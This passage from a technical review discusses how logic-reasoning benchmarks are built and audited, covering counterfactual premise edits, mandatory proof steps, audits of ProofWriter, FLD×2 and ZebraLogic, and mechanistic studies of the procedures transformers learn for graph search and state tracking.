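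Lack of practice doesn't explain the failure, because Juran and colleagues made many of the "unknown" training examples by deleting a premise from a proof. With the best training mixture, the model also learned to respond to a different one-sentence edit. On pairs that differed only in whether a sentence said the listed facts were complete, the model changed its answer exactly when it should have in about four out of five cases. Evidently, a model can learn to respond to one kind of edit without learning to respond to another.

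Larger models can make the opposite mistake. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, at low reasoning effort, solved only 10% of the problems that required at least 13 steps and had "true" or "false" as the answer. It usually answered "unknown", and in every error that Juran and colleagues traced by hand, the premise it reported missing was in the text. It scored at least 97% on problems whose answer was "unknown". This model would therefore look excellent on a premise-removal test that scored only the edited problems, so researchers should count a pair as correct only if the model answers both problems correctly.

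### Edits that cannot make a query false

Roy and colleagues list three ways of making false problems in their 2025 comparison of encoder and decoder models.

- Missing premise: remove a random condition from a rule that ends in the query's adjective.
- Distractor chain: add rules that derive unrelated properties.
- Near-synonym swap: replace a condition with a similar adjective that is already among the facts.

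As described, none of these edits can make a provable query unprovable. A rule with fewer conditions is easier to apply, adding rules never invalidates a proof, and a condition that is already a fact is satisfied. The labels should still be correct, because a solver computes them after the edit. But either the edits start from queries that were already unprovable, or the program must differ slightly from the description. One of the printed examples is unprovable because a rule has a condition that no fact satisfies, which is what "missing premise" normally means.

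The three ideas work if the designer applies them to facts. For example, "Lena is patient" could become "Lena is tolerant". A model that treats the two words as equivalent will still answer "true", although the rule requires patience. The swap also keeps the number and length of the statements the same, so the designer doesn't need to add a premise to compensate. Deleting the fact requires a replacement premise, which can come from a distractor chain.

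A perfect score on this test, such as GPT-5's, means the model answered every kind of false problem correctly. For the other models, overall accuracy could hide a complete failure on near-synonyms, so a designer should report accuracy on each kind separately.

### Traces of the editing

Editing a premise can introduce new cues. In the original problem about Lena, each fact matches a condition of some rule. After the replacement, no rule mentions being curious, so a model could learn to answer "false" whenever a fact is unused, without following the reasoning tree.

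Editing in both directions helps because knowing that a problem was edited is no longer enough to determine its answer. But the two directions use different editing procedures, which may leave different traces.

Vompa and Tammet also point out that a model that can tell edited problems from originals can use the original correlations on the originals and the reversed ones on the edited problems. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, such a model could predict about 66% of the answers from the number of rules that end in the query's adjective, compared with 55% for a model that cannot tell the groups apart. The low combined correlations would not reveal this. They acknowledge that pairing also leaves some correlation between the answer and more complex features of a problem's structure.

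A symmetrical edit avoids most of this. The designer can take a random rules-first problem, swap the conclusions of two rules, and keep both versions if their answers differ and their logical depths match. The sampler was equally likely to produce either version first, so there is no difference to detect between original and edited problems. Both versions also contain each word the same number of times. However, most swaps will not change the answer, and the designer has to discard them.

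For less symmetrical edits, a designer can train a classifier to distinguish original problems from edited ones, and should also check the correlations separately in each group. Traces of editing matter much less when the pairs are used only for testing, as they were by Sanyal and colleagues, because a model that has never trained on edited problems cannot have learned to link those traces to answers.

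### One pair for each fact and rule

A single pair tests whether the answer depends on one premise, so a model can pass it without using the rest of the tree. In the problem about Lena, for example, a model could use a shortcut and answer "true" if at least one condition of the rule ending in "thorough" appears among the facts. The proof uses two facts and two rules, so a full set of pairs needs four edits, one for each premise.

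| Edit to the original problem | Correct answer | Shortcut's answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Lena is curious" becomes "Lena is quiet" | False | False |
| The rule for "thorough" requires neat and hasty | False | False |
| "Lena is patient" becomes "Lena is quiet" | False | True |
| The rule for "careful" requires noisy | False | True |

The shortcut passes both pairs near the root of the tree and fails both pairs further down. A dataset that edited only the last rule would miss it completely. (The last two edits also stop forward chaining at once, so a real problem would need more rules to keep the depth at two.)

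The set should also include edits to distractors, such as the rule about noisy people. Changing that rule should not affect the answer, and a model that changes its answer is reacting to the edit itself.

A model could still pass by checking that all four premises are present. Editing two premises together can rule this out. If Lena is no longer patient but the problem now states that she is careful, the query is true again, because in the reasoning tree patience matters only as a way of showing that she is careful. A model that only checks for the original four premises would answer "false".

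A pair can also differ in its reasoning tree but share the same answer. Juran and colleagues made two versions of each problem by adding one premise. In the first version, the premise bypassed most of the proof, while in the second it had different names and left the proof intact. The number of unavoidable steps averaged 1.77 in the first version and 10.82 in the second. The problems were used as training data, but they would also suit a probe because the gold tree changes while nearly all of the text stays the same. However, the model could ignore the bypass and follow the longer proof.

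All of these tests require each premise to be necessary. If the problem about Lena contained another way to prove that she is thorough, a model that reasoned perfectly would answer "true" after every edit in the table.

### Using the same pairs inside a model

A researcher can also use these pairs to test whether a model represents the intermediate conclusions, by copying activations between the two runs as Nguyen and colleagues did. Replacing a premise can keep the two texts aligned token by token, whereas deleting one shifts every token after it.

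In the problem about Lena, two of the four edits, the ones to patience and to the rule for "careful", stop the model from concluding that she is careful. If the model follows the tree and stores that conclusion at the end of the rule for "careful", copying the activation there from the original run should restore the answer "true" after either of these edits. It should not restore that answer after the other two edits, because Lena is still careful in those problems and something else needed for the answer is missing.

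The copied activation might carry only the information that Lena is patient, which later layers could use in some other way. To check, the researcher can copy the activation from a problem in which Lena is careful for another reason, for example because she is quiet and quiet people are careful. If this also restores the answer, the model is probably using the intermediate conclusion that she is careful rather than the fact that she is patient.

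Copying activations from the end of the prompt would be much less informative, because the model may already have worked out the answer by then. If it has, the copy would restore "true" after all four edits, whether or not the model had used a tree.

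## Proof steps that every solution must make

A full set of counterfactual pairs shows which premises the answer depends on, but not how a model combines them. In the problem about Ivo, he is quiet, quiet people are tidy, tidy people are calm, and calm people are kind. A solver can derive Ivo's properties one by one, or start by merging the last two rules into "tidy people are kind". Both routes use the same four statements but produce different intermediate conclusions.

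A generator usually records only one proof per problem. It samples a proof with, say, five steps, states the leaves as premises, adds distractors and labels the problem as depth five. Juran and colleagues point out that such a planted proof shows that five steps are enough, but not that they are necessary. The problem may have a shorter proof, or several proofs with no step in common. A model could then solve it by valid reasoning, without using any surface cue, and never build the gold tree.

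### A chain with 42 proofs

Juran and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of five implications, where "a → b" means "if a, then b".

- Premises: a, a → b, b → c, c → d, d → e, e → f.
- Query: f.

The planted proof uses modus ponens five times. Modus ponens is the rule that derives b from a and a → b. If modus ponens is the only rule available, the solver has to derive b, c, d, e and f in that order.

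If the solver may also use hypothetical syllogism, which merges a → b and b → c into a → c, it can combine any two neighbours in the list of premises, which leaves a shorter chain of the same kind. The number of proofs is therefore the number of ways to bracket six items in a row, which is 42. Each proof uses all six premises and takes five steps, but no step occurs in all 42 proofs.

Counting the brackets also shows how often each planted step occurs.

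| Planted step | Derives b | Derives c | Derives d | Derives e | Derives f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs that contain it, out of 42 | 14 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 |

The five counts add up to 42, which is also the number of proofs, so a proof picked at random shares an average of one of its five steps with the planted proof. A model that followed such a proof perfectly would score about 20% on average when graded against the planted one.

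### Mandatory steps and minimal premise sets

To measure what a problem requires, Juran and colleagues first fix a set of inference rules. A rule application is one use of a rule, with its inputs and its conclusion. A mandatory step is a rule application that occurs in every proof of the answer. The smallest proof has the fewest rule applications, and the shallowest proof has the fewest levels. These can be different proofs.

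A program can find the mandatory steps without listing every proof. Mandatory steps appear in every proof, so the program finds any one proof and tests only its steps. For each step, it forbids that one rule application and derives everything that still follows. If the results no longer include the query, the step is mandatory.

A minimal premise set is a set of premises from which the answer follows, but no longer follows if any one premise is removed. This definition doesn't refer to inference rules. A solver can check it directly by removing each premise in turn and testing whether the answer still follows from the rest.

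A problem without mandatory steps can still be hard. For example, it might have two ten-step proofs that share no steps. Juran and colleagues divide such problems into four groups.

- Given: the query is already one of the premises.
- One step: a single rule application gives the answer, and more than one will do.
- Re-routed: every proof takes two or more steps, and the proofs combine the same premises in different ways.
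- Over-determined: every proof takes two or more steps, and there are several minimal premise sets.

Suppose a problem has six premises: a starting fact and a chain of five implications leading from it to f. Adding the premises g, g → h and h → f would provide a second proof of f, so a solver could ignore the original six premises.

Re-routing and over-determination affect a probe differently. When a problem is re-routed, the gold tree still identifies the useful statements correctly, but its heights and intermediate conclusions are only one option. A probe like the one Hou and colleagues built could therefore get a fair usefulness score and a meaningless height score on that problem. When a problem is over-determined, even the list of useful statements is only one option.

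The two cases are easy to confuse because researchers count proofs differently. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a derivation path as a minimal premise set. By that definition, the chain with 42 proofs has one path.

### Why "avoidable" is a firmer verdict than "required"

Juran and colleagues prove that adding valid inference rules can make a mandatory step avoidable but never the reverse. Every existing proof remains valid, so any step that one of them avoids is still avoidable, and new proofs may avoid more steps. For the same reason, the minimum proof size and depth can't increase.

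If an audit finds that a step is avoidable, adding another valid rule can't change that finding. But a single added rule may overturn a finding that a step is required, because it may allow a proof that skips the step. In the chain, adding hypothetical syllogism reduces the number of required steps from five to zero.

The effect is usually less drastic. When Juran and colleagues added rules that perform two steps at once, the average number of mandatory steps in a set of problems fell from 11.1 to 8.7. The problems with the most mandatory steps before the change mostly still had the most afterwards, with a rank correlation of .83 between the two counts.

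Calling a step "avoidable" means only that some correct reasoner could leave it out. A model that had never learned to merge implications would still have to take all five steps of the chain.

Claims about premises don't depend on the rules in this way. If every minimal premise set contains the fact that Ivo is quiet, every valid argument from the premises must use that fact, whatever its rules.

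### How much existing datasets require

Juran and colleagues translated several datasets into formal logic and measured the average number of steps a problem in each one requires. For Blocksworld, a planning task about stacking blocks, a step is an action in a plan.

| Problems | Claimed depth | Smallest proof | Mandatory steps | No mandatory step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, depth 5 | 5 | 5.05 | 4.74 | 0.7% |
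| FLD×2, depth 5 | 5 | 3.08 | 2.08 | 18% |
| ZebraLogic, single cells | – | at most 3.48 | 0.84 | 71% |
| Blocksworld | – | 7.6 | 6.3 | 0% |

ProofWriter does well, with 94% of the smallest proof mandatory at depth five. This may seem to conflict with the thousands of proofs that Tafjord and colleagues report for some questions. It also seems to conflict with Saha, Yadav and Bansal (2021), in *multiPRover*, who counted proofs in the closely related RuleTaker data. They found more than one correct proof for 7% of the questions at depth zero and 23% at depth five. But proofs of the same question often overlap. Among questions with four proofs, Saha and colleagues found that about 75% had at least one statement and one connection common to all four. If 23% of the audited questions also have several proofs, the figures in the table imply that their alternatives together make only one or two of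 the five steps avoidable on average. (Wu and colleagues list ProofWriter and RuleTaker as having one path per question, which doesn't fit these counts.)

*Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus* (2024) introduced FLD×2, a training dataset whose problems come with planted proofs. As the claimed depth rises from one to five, the average number of mandatory steps rises only from 0.84 to 2.08, while the average number of minimal proofs rises from 1.0 to 3.6. Part of the gap between five and 2.08 arises because FLD×2 counts applying a general statement to an individual as a step and the audit doesn't. Without those steps, the claimed length is 4.35. The rest of the gap is real, because about half of the depth-five problems have a shortcut and the others often allow the same premises to be combined in several orders.

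FLD×2's poor result does not seem to come from the rules Juran and colleagues chose. When they repeated the audit with FLD×2's own rules, including contraposition, which turns a → b into "if not b, then not a", the average number of mandatory steps at depth five fell further, to 1.37. A more serious concern than the choice of rules is that the averages leave out 35% of the depth-five problems. Their rules could not derive these problems, mostly because the proofs make temporary assumptions.

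FLD×2's gold premises are always the only minimal premise set. A researcher could therefore use the dataset to test whether a probe finds the useful statements, but not whether it finds their order.

*ZebraLogic* (2025) contains 1,000 logic grid puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house. Every clue is necessary for the complete solution, but 71% of the cells that a solver can fill in without trying cases have no mandatory step. This 71% is made up of the 33% that are re-routed, the 32% that are given or take one step, and only 6% that are over-determined. A model can therefore get a cell right while ignoring most of the interactions between clues that make the whole puzzle hard. The program that counts proofs hit its limit on 46% of the cells, so the length of the smallest proof is an upper bound, but this doesn't affect the count of mandatory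 steps.

For two further datasets, Juran and colleagues checked only the premises. ProverQA gives each problem a chain of reasoning verified by a theorem prover. The premises in the chain are always enough to reach the answer, but a smaller set is also enough in 8% of the easy problems, 30% of the medium ones and 54% of the hard ones. The verification guarantees that the chain is valid, but not that all of it is necessary. Unnecessary premises are most common in the problems labeled "hard", which a researcher looking for deep reasoning would be most likely to use.

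Wu and colleagues designed LogicGraph's problems to have multiple proofs. Each of the 900 problems has between 2 and 19 minimal premise sets, and they aim to list them all. The audit could completely check the lists for all the small and medium problems and about a quarter of the large ones, and it found no errors in them. None of the large problems, which have at least eight premise sets each, contains a fact or rule that every proof needs, although reaching the answer still requires reasoning.

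Researchers have noticed the same gap outside logic. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) looks at questions about what one person thinks another person thinks, and compares their nesting depth with the number of distinct events that support the layers of belief. It cites earlier work in which people could solve some deeply nested questions by following only part of the chain, and did much worse once the researchers blocked that shortcut.

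### Scoring a tree when several are correct

When steps are optional, comparing a recovered tree with one gold tree can penalize a model for following another valid proof or credit it for steps that its answer never depended on. Suppose the chain of five implications also contained the premise a → f. A model might derive b and c while reading, and a probe might find them, but the model could have derived its answer directly from a and a → f.

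*Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (2021) measured how much automatic scoring underrates a model by marking valid trees wrong. A version of T5 generated trees that explain the answers to science questions. On the easiest task, where the model received only the sentences used in the gold tree, 35.6% of its trees matched the gold tree completely. The researchers rated 50 randomly chosen trees by hand and judged 58% correct. With only 50 trees, the true figure could be anywhere from about 44% to 72%, but that whole range is above the automatic score.

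The usual cause was a difference in how the model and the gold tree grouped sentences. If the gold tree combines three sentences in one step and the model combines two of them first, the model gets full marks for its choice of sentences but zero for its steps.

Saparov and He ran into this with written reasoning on PrOntoQA, where each problem has only one proof if modus ponens is the only rule. They scored proofs under several standards, from requiring every step of the gold proof to allowing skipped steps and merged rules. Across 48 experiments, proof scores tracked answer accuracy best under the most permissive standard and poorly under the strictest. They conclude that the permissive standard is the better measure of reasoning. This is suggestive but somewhat circular here, because whether accurate answers reflect reasoning is the question.

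One remedy is to accept any correct proof. Tafjord and colleagues recorded all the proofs their rules allow and counted a generated proof as correct if it exactly matched any of them. Saha and colleagues also measured recall, the share of the recorded proofs that a model finds. Recall is the wrong measure for a probe because a model needs only one proof to answer. In LogicGraph, for example, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote at least one valid proof for 96% of the problems but found only 60% of the minimal premise sets, even though the prompt asked for as many as possible.

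A list of proofs is complete only relative to the inference rules used to generate it. ProofWriter's lists contain no proofs that merge two rules, so Hou and colleagues had to exclude deeper problems even after removing problems with several recorded trees.

A solver can check a proof without a list of required steps. Wu and colleagues translate each step of a written proof into formal logic, check that it follows from the statements it cites, and then check that the answer follows from the premises the proof used. Their method agreed with human judges on 95% of proofs, compared with 84% for the best language model they tried as a judge, which also received a reference proof. A researcher could similarly check a tree recovered from attention, provided the probe predicts which statements combine and not just how high each one is in the tree.

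But accepting more trees makes it easier to succeed by chance. In the chain of five implications, every way of bracketing the premises is a valid proof. A probe that joined neighbouring statements at random would get a perfect score if the scoring rule accepted all 42 trees, but would get only 20% of the steps right if the rule accepted only the planted tree. The researcher therefore has to score any baseline under the same rule as the probe.

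This effect can be large. Juran and colleagues trained a small model to write proofs and checked whether the premises it cited were enough to give the answer, without comparing them to a gold proof. The premises were enough in 63% of held-out problems with true or false answers, compared with the 29% in which random sets of premises of the same size would have been enough.

A simpler remedy is to remove every problem with several proofs, but then the dataset tests only whether a model follows the tree when there is just one. This also removes a larger share of deep problems than of shallow ones, 23% at depth five and 7% at depth zero by the counts of Saha and colleagues. It would remove every problem in LogicGraph.

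Researchers could instead score only the mandatory steps. Any model that reasons with the stated rules has to make these steps, whichever proof it follows, so missing one is a real failure, and the scoring doesn't penalize the model's choices at other steps. But this may leave few steps to score. FLD×2 problems of depth five have about two mandatory steps each, and the chain with 42 proofs has none.

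### Building problems without a bypass

The alternative is to build problems that require every planned step. PROOFPLANT, a program by Juran and colleagues, does this roughly as follows.

1. It receives a request for a certain answer, certain kinds of steps or a certain tree shape, and some distractors.
2. It starts from the query and works backward. It picks a rule that could produce the query, creates the inputs that rule needs, and then treats those inputs in the same way.
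3. Before adding a step, it checks whether the step would complete a pattern with a known bypass. If so, it picks another.
4. It fills in names and properties, adds the distractors and has a solver confirm the answer.
5. It tests whether every planned step is mandatory and whether the tree has the requested shape. If so, it outputs the problem with a certificate.
6. If the test finds a bypass, the program works out which part of the proof caused it, turns that part into a general pattern, adds the pattern to its list and tries again.

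One pattern on the list is a modus ponens whose input fact comes from another modus ponens. When hypothetical syllogism is available, a proof can always use it to avoid deriving that fact, as in the chain. The list for propositional logic has only six patterns because the same few bypasses recur with different contents.

The patterns are useful because a bypass in a small fragment remains a bypass in a larger problem. Extra premises never invalidate a proof, so the solver can still replace that part of the planned proof with the bypass. Juran and colleagues prove this provided that no step occurs twice in the proof and different symbols in the pattern stand for different things in the problem. When they deliberately let symbols coincide, the guarantee failed in 6 of 5,219 cases. Such failures do little harm here because a pattern can only make the program reject a problem, and every problem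 it accepts must still pass the full test.

Here is a problem with the same logical structure as one of theirs.

- Nora or Kenji is at home.
- Jonas is at work.
- If Tara is away, then Grace is busy.
- Grace is not busy.
- If Jonas is at work, then the following rule applies: if Tara is not away, Nora is not at home and Bob is tired.
- Query: Kenji is at home.

The proof has five steps. Grace is not busy, so Tara is not away. Jonas is at work, so the rule inside the last premise applies. Together, these two conclusions give "Nora is not at home and Bob is tired". The solver then extracts "Nora is not at home" and concludes that Kenji is at home. Under the rules Juran and colleagues used, this is the only minimal proof, and all five steps are required.

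### Why not generate problems and keep the good ones?

A designer could generate problems in the ordinary way and discard those with optional steps. This works for short proofs, but fewer problems remain as proofs get longer. Among propositional problems, 52% of those with eight planned steps need every step, compared with 5% of those with 30. For a logic with general statements such as "all A are B", the share falls from 50% to 15%.

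Longer proofs have more places for a bypass, and a single bypass disqualifies a problem. Removing distractors doesn't help when the bypass uses only the premises of the intended proof, as in the chain. If the propositional share kept falling at the same rate, about one in 500 problems would still qualify at 60 steps. PROOFPLANT succeeds on at least 99% of requests at that length.

At 30 steps, filtering took 0.27 seconds of computing per usable propositional problem, compared with 0.058 for PROOFPLANT. This difference doesn't matter for a study that needs a few thousand problems of moderate depth.

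Controlling the shape of the trees may matter more. Juran and colleagues divided trees with true or false answers into 140 classes by the length of the longest chain of mandatory steps and the number of places where chains join. With 380 problems from each method, PROOFPLANT covered all 140 classes in each of five logics, while ordinary generation covered 78 to 88. If most problems in a dataset have a similar shape, a probe can score well by predicting the typical tree.

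### What the independent checker verifies

The program that tests for mandatory steps could contain a mistake, so each problem comes with a certificate that lists its proof, mandatory steps and necessary premises. A checker that shares no code with the generator confirms that each step in the proof follows by one of the rules. It then forbids each step in turn and derives everything that still follows. The certificate must list as mandatory exactly those steps whose removal makes the query underivable.

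If the answer is "unknown", there is no proof to check, so the certificate describes small imaginary worlds in which all the premises hold, with the query true in one and false in another. The checker can evaluate these worlds directly.

The checker accepted all 540 certificates in a test across nine logics. Juran and colleagues then corrupted the certificates, for example by altering a step or leaving out a mandatory one. The checker rejected every corruption that made a certificate wrong. It accepted two altered worlds, but both still satisfied the conditions.

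The checker doesn't verify the inference rules or the translation of the logic into the solver's language, though Juran and colleagues test the rules for validity separately. It also checks only the formal problem, so it can't detect unclear English or surface features that give away the answer. In their own problems with many mandatory steps, for example, queries whose answer was "false" tended to contain a negation. A designer still has to balance the answers and run the other tests for cues.

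### A model may use other rules

The most serious objection is that nothing requires a model to use the rules in the certificate. If we add contraposition to the rules for the problem about Kenji, the solver can turn "if Tara is away, then Grace is busy" into "if Grace is not busy, then Tara is not away" and merge it with the rule about Nora and Bob. It then never has to conclude separately that Tara is not away. This makes at least two of the five mandatory steps avoidable, although the problem is the same.

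Some models do merge rules. Saparov and He gave InstructGPT examples that contained only single applications of modus ponens. But on five-step problems with invented categories, about 2.4% of its written steps were valid only if merging is allowed, and another 2.4% skipped an intermediate conclusion. These shares are small, and written steps may not reflect what happens inside a model. But the three-layer transformer that Tian and colleagues studied effectively merged rules internally, by joining the later links of a chain before it had followed the earlier ones.

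Certifying problems under as many plausible rules as possible is safest because, by the monotonicity result, a step that is mandatory under a large set of rules is also mandatory under any subset that can still solve the problem. However, once hypothetical syllogism is included, PROOFPLANT never produces a plain chain of modus ponens, such as the problem about Ivo. A researcher who wants to study such chains has to leave that rule out and find another way to show that the model doesn't merge rules.

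No list of rules can completely settle which steps are unavoidable, because one could always add a rule that goes from all the premises to the answer in a single step. Such a rule seems artificial for a 30-step proof, but a network may well have learned something like it for common two-step patterns. A certificate therefore supports only the claim that a model must make these steps if it solves the problem by the listed rules. Researchers have to determine by experiment whether the model uses those rules.

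### Problems with one proof may be unusual

Making every step mandatory also restricts which problems a dataset can include. Real arguments often have some redundancy. Wu and colleagues give the example of a person who can enter a vault with a PIN, a fingerprint or an escort, any one of which is enough to conclude that the person can get in. A model that follows the reasoning tree when a problem has only one might do something else when it has many.

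There is some evidence that this difference affects how well models perform. Juran and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b on FLD×2 and found that, after adjusting for proof length, it did better on problems whose smallest proof was fully mandatory than on problems whose premises it could combine in several ways. They found no such effect for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In training, the number of proofs made little difference to accuracy. A small model trained on problems with several proofs scored within three percentage points of one trained on problems with a single proof, on all eight tests. Similar accuracy doesn't imply that the two models use similar internal procedures, however.

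In FOLIO, a dataset of logic problems written by people, 93% of the problems that Juran and colleagues could analyse in a corrected version have only one minimal premise set. They could not count the proofs, because FOLIO uses kinds of statements that their rules don't cover. Restricting a dataset to problems with one minimal premise set may therefore reduce realism only a little, but restricting it to problems with one reasoning tree remains a stronger assumption.

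Researchers can use a set of problems that each have a single proof, along with a matched set whose problems have a few known alternative proofs. The single-proof set gives a clear gold tree. Scoring the model against all the known proofs in the matched set then shows whether the result carries over to problems where the model has a choice.

Some models can solve problems with long mandatory proofs, but others usually can't. On problems with 13 to 20 mandatory steps and a true or false answer, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right every time and Google's Gemma-4-31B was right 95% of the time. But gpt-oss-120b solved only 10% of these problems at low reasoning effort and 13% at high effort. DeepSeek-V4-Flash could reason in writing before answering, so its score doesn't show that a model could carry out such a proof internally, where a probe of its attention would have to find it.

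## Different correct procedures on the same balanced data

The strongest claim researchers make for a well-built dataset is that only a tree-structured procedure can solve it.

1. The dataset has no usable cues, so any procedure that relies on cues gets some problems wrong.
2. The model gets every problem right.
3. The model therefore uses a procedure that is correct for these problems.
4. Only one correct procedure exists, and it builds the gold tree.
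5. The model therefore builds the gold tree.

A careful designer can remove nearly all the cues, but the claim that only one correct procedure exists is usually false. For example, the recursive and cumulative strategies both solve nested sums, and a problem with several proofs has several correct trees. Any two correct procedures give the same answer to every problem, so a set of problems and answers can't show which one a model uses, however well balanced the set is.

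Once a model reaches its limits, its answers do provide some evidence of which procedure it uses. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a procedure that takes one layer per step will start to fail on shallower problems than one that covers several steps per layer. But this only helps if the test problems are deep enough for the model to fail.

The alternative is to control the data first and then look inside the model. Two studies of path-finding did this and found different procedures.

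### Graph search with the heuristics removed

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to search graphs whose vertices are joined by one-way links that never form a loop. The model receives the links in random order, along with a start vertex and a goal vertex, and has to name the next vertex on a path from the start to the goal. Each link works like a Horn rule with one condition, such as "If Alice is calm, then Alice is kind", so finding a path amounts to finding a proof. Training went much the same way when the researchers wrote the links as such sentences.

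They measure a problem's difficulty by its lookahead, the length of the path to the goal or of the longest wrong branch, whichever is shorter. If the path has six links but the only wrong branch ends after two, a model can rule out that branch by searching two steps, so the lookahead is two.

The naive way to create such problems is to put the vertices in a row, give each one between one and four random parents from earlier in the row, and pick the start and goal at random. With 41 vertices, the lookahead is typically one or two, and lookaheads above six are extremely rare. A model can do well on these problems by checking only the first link or two. The model that Saparov and colleagues trained on them had low accuracy even at a lookahead of five, although its training data included such problems.

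Their balanced distribution makes every lookahead equally common. It builds each graph as follows.

1. It creates a chain of links from the start to the goal, as long as the chosen lookahead.
2. It attaches other chains to the start that are equally long or one link longer, so that the wrong branches go at least as deep as the right one.
3. It adds a chain that leads into the start. Otherwise, the start would be the only vertex with no incoming link.
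4. It adds further vertices with random links in both directions, so that the number of links at a vertex says little about its role, and then shuffles the names.

A six-layer model trained on 883 million of these problems was nearly perfect on new ones, and also on problems from the naive distribution.

To find out how the model worked, Saparov and colleagues changed its attention weights one at a time and identified those that affected the output. They then altered vertex names and positions in the input to find out what information each of those weights depended on. They combined the results into a map of the computation for each problem.

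The maps fit a procedure called path merging. At each vertex, the model stores the set of vertices reachable from it. In each layer, the model adds to this set the one stored at one of its outermost members. For example, if B leads to D and D leads to F, the model adds F to B's set. The distance covered can double with each layer, and the model merges sets at all vertices at once, including those irrelevant to the goal.

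Saparov and colleagues examined 2,000 problems and found an unbroken series of merges from the path to the answer in almost all of them, but not in an untrained model. However, the analysis discards any attention that fits neither merging nor copying from vertices connected to the start or goal, so it is good evidence that the model merges paths but weaker evidence that the model does nothing else. They acknowledge that the model may use other procedures on some problems.

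### Climbing from the goal one level per layer

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) found a procedure much closer to backward chaining. They generated random binary trees with 16 vertices and chose a leaf as the goal. The model received the links in random order, followed by the goal and the root, and had to write out the path from the root to the goal. Only one such path exists, so each problem has a single correct answer. Their transformer had six layers with one attention head each. After training on 150,000 trees, it got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

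In the first layer, the model copies each link's starting vertex to the position of its end vertex and copies the goal to the end of the prompt. In each later layer, the attention head finds the link that leads to the current vertex and adds that link's starting vertex to the path. The model climbs one level of the tree per layer, for up to five links.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested this with causal scrubbing, a method that swaps activations that should be interchangeable if the hypothesis is right. For example, if the head in layer three only contributes the goal's grandparent, replacing its output with the output from any other tree in which the goal has the same grandparent should not affect performance. For paths of up to five links, the model kept close to 100% of its performance after such swaps. This is stronger evidence than a probe gives, because the swap changes everything in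 the head's output except the information that should matter under the hypothesis.

For longer paths, the model uses two more mechanisms, the first of which is a form of path merging. At positions whose content it no longer needs, such as commas, the model starts additional climbs from other vertices before the goal appears in the input, and later joins the results to the main path. A probe recovered these extra paths with an F1 score of 92.8. When the researchers replaced the activations at these positions with those from another tree, the output did not change for paths of up to four links, barely changed for five, and changed considerably for longer ones.

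The other mechanism is a one-step lookahead. In the last two layers, the model raises the score of every child of the current vertex that is not a leaf. This is partly valid reasoning, since a leaf that isn't the goal can't lead to it. But it also lets the model choose the right child without connecting that child to the goal. In a tree with only 16 vertices, a long path leaves few vertices for side branches, so the wrong child is often a leaf. Shuffling the links did not remove this cue.

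The researchers trained the model on shuffled links but examined it only on prompts that listed them from the leaves up to the root. They report that the model seems to work similarly with other orders, apart from details such as which positions hold the extra paths.

### Both procedures on one graph

We can compare idealised versions of the two procedures on a small graph with two branches.

- A → B → C → D → E
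- A → F → G → H → I
- Start: A. Goal: E. Which vertex comes next?

The answer is B. The table shows what each procedure has stored after each layer.

| Layer | Climbing, at the end of the prompt | Merging, at B | Merging, at F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E | C | G |
| 2 | D, E | C, D | G, H |
| 3 | C, D, E | C, D, E | G, H, I |
| 4 | B, C, D, E | – | – |
| 5 | A, B, C, D, E | – | – |

By layer three, the merged links show that B leads to E, and the next layer can compare B with F and choose B. Climbing does not connect the goal to A until layer five. The difference grows quickly with distance. If B were eight links from the goal, merging would connect them in layer four and climbing in layer nine.

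If we treat the links as rules and A as a given fact, the gold tree derives B, C, D and E in turn. Climbing visits the same steps in reverse. Merging combines rules into new ones, such as "C leads to E", which the gold tree doesn't contain, and it does just as much work on the branch through F. Both models would be reasoning correctly, but a probe like the one Hou and colleagues used, which reads only attention from the end of the prompt, could recover a clean tree from the climbing model and much less of one from the merging model.

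*Spectral Journey* (2025) reports that transformers trained to find shortest paths learned a numerical representation of the graph related to its spectral decomposition, a mathematical summary of how the links connect. Distances between links in this kind of representation are enough to approximate shortest paths without following them link by link.

The two path-finding studies differed in their data, their output and whether tokens could attend to later ones, so any of these differences could explain why the models learned different procedures.

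### Two procedures from the same training task

Different models can also learn different procedures for the same task. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to follow a row of objects through a series of rearrangements and give the order after each one. If every rearrangement is equally likely, the answers are balanced across all possible orders, because the table that combines two rearrangements is a Latin square.

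Li and colleagues first worked out four procedures that a transformer might use.

- Step by step: apply one rearrangement per layer.
- All at once: combine all the rearrangements in a fixed number of layers, however many there are. (This is known to be possible for three objects.)
- Merging: combine neighbouring rearrangements, then neighbouring pairs, and so on.
- Parity first: work out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, then find the right one by merging.

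Their models always learned either merging or parity first, and which one a model learned was largely a matter of chance. Both give correct answers, but the parity version was sometimes less reliable on long sequences. The researchers could push a model towards either procedure by first training it on a related task that encouraged or discouraged using parity.

To identify the procedures, they changed the first rearrangement in a sequence and then restored the original activations for part of the text at a particular layer. They measured how much of the original answer this brought back:

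(*D*ₚ − *D*₀) / (*D*₁ − *D*₀)

Here *D* is the log-probability of the original answer minus that of the answer to the changed sequence. *D*₁ is its value in the original run, *D*₀ in the changed run, and *D*ₚ in the changed run with some activations restored. A score of one means the restored activations bring back the original answer completely, and zero means they have no effect.

The amount of text one has to restore grows by one rearrangement per layer under step-by-step processing and doubles with each layer under merging. The parity-first procedure shows the same pattern as merging if the original and changed sequences have the same parity. If their parities differ, one has to restore everything up to the answer in all but the earliest layers. Testing sequence pairs of both kinds therefore lets a researcher distinguish parity-first from merging, even though the two procedures always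 give the same answer.

### Problems too deep for the model

Even without surface cues, the training data can influence which procedure a model learns. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the depth of the problems can determine whether a model learns an algorithm or a shortcut.

Their task is to determine whether a path connects each pair of vertices in a graph with two-way links. An exact solution uses a table *A* with a 1 wherever two vertices are linked or a vertex is paired with itself. Repeatedly multiplying the table by itself gives *A*^*k*, where an entry is positive exactly when the two vertices are at most *k* links apart.

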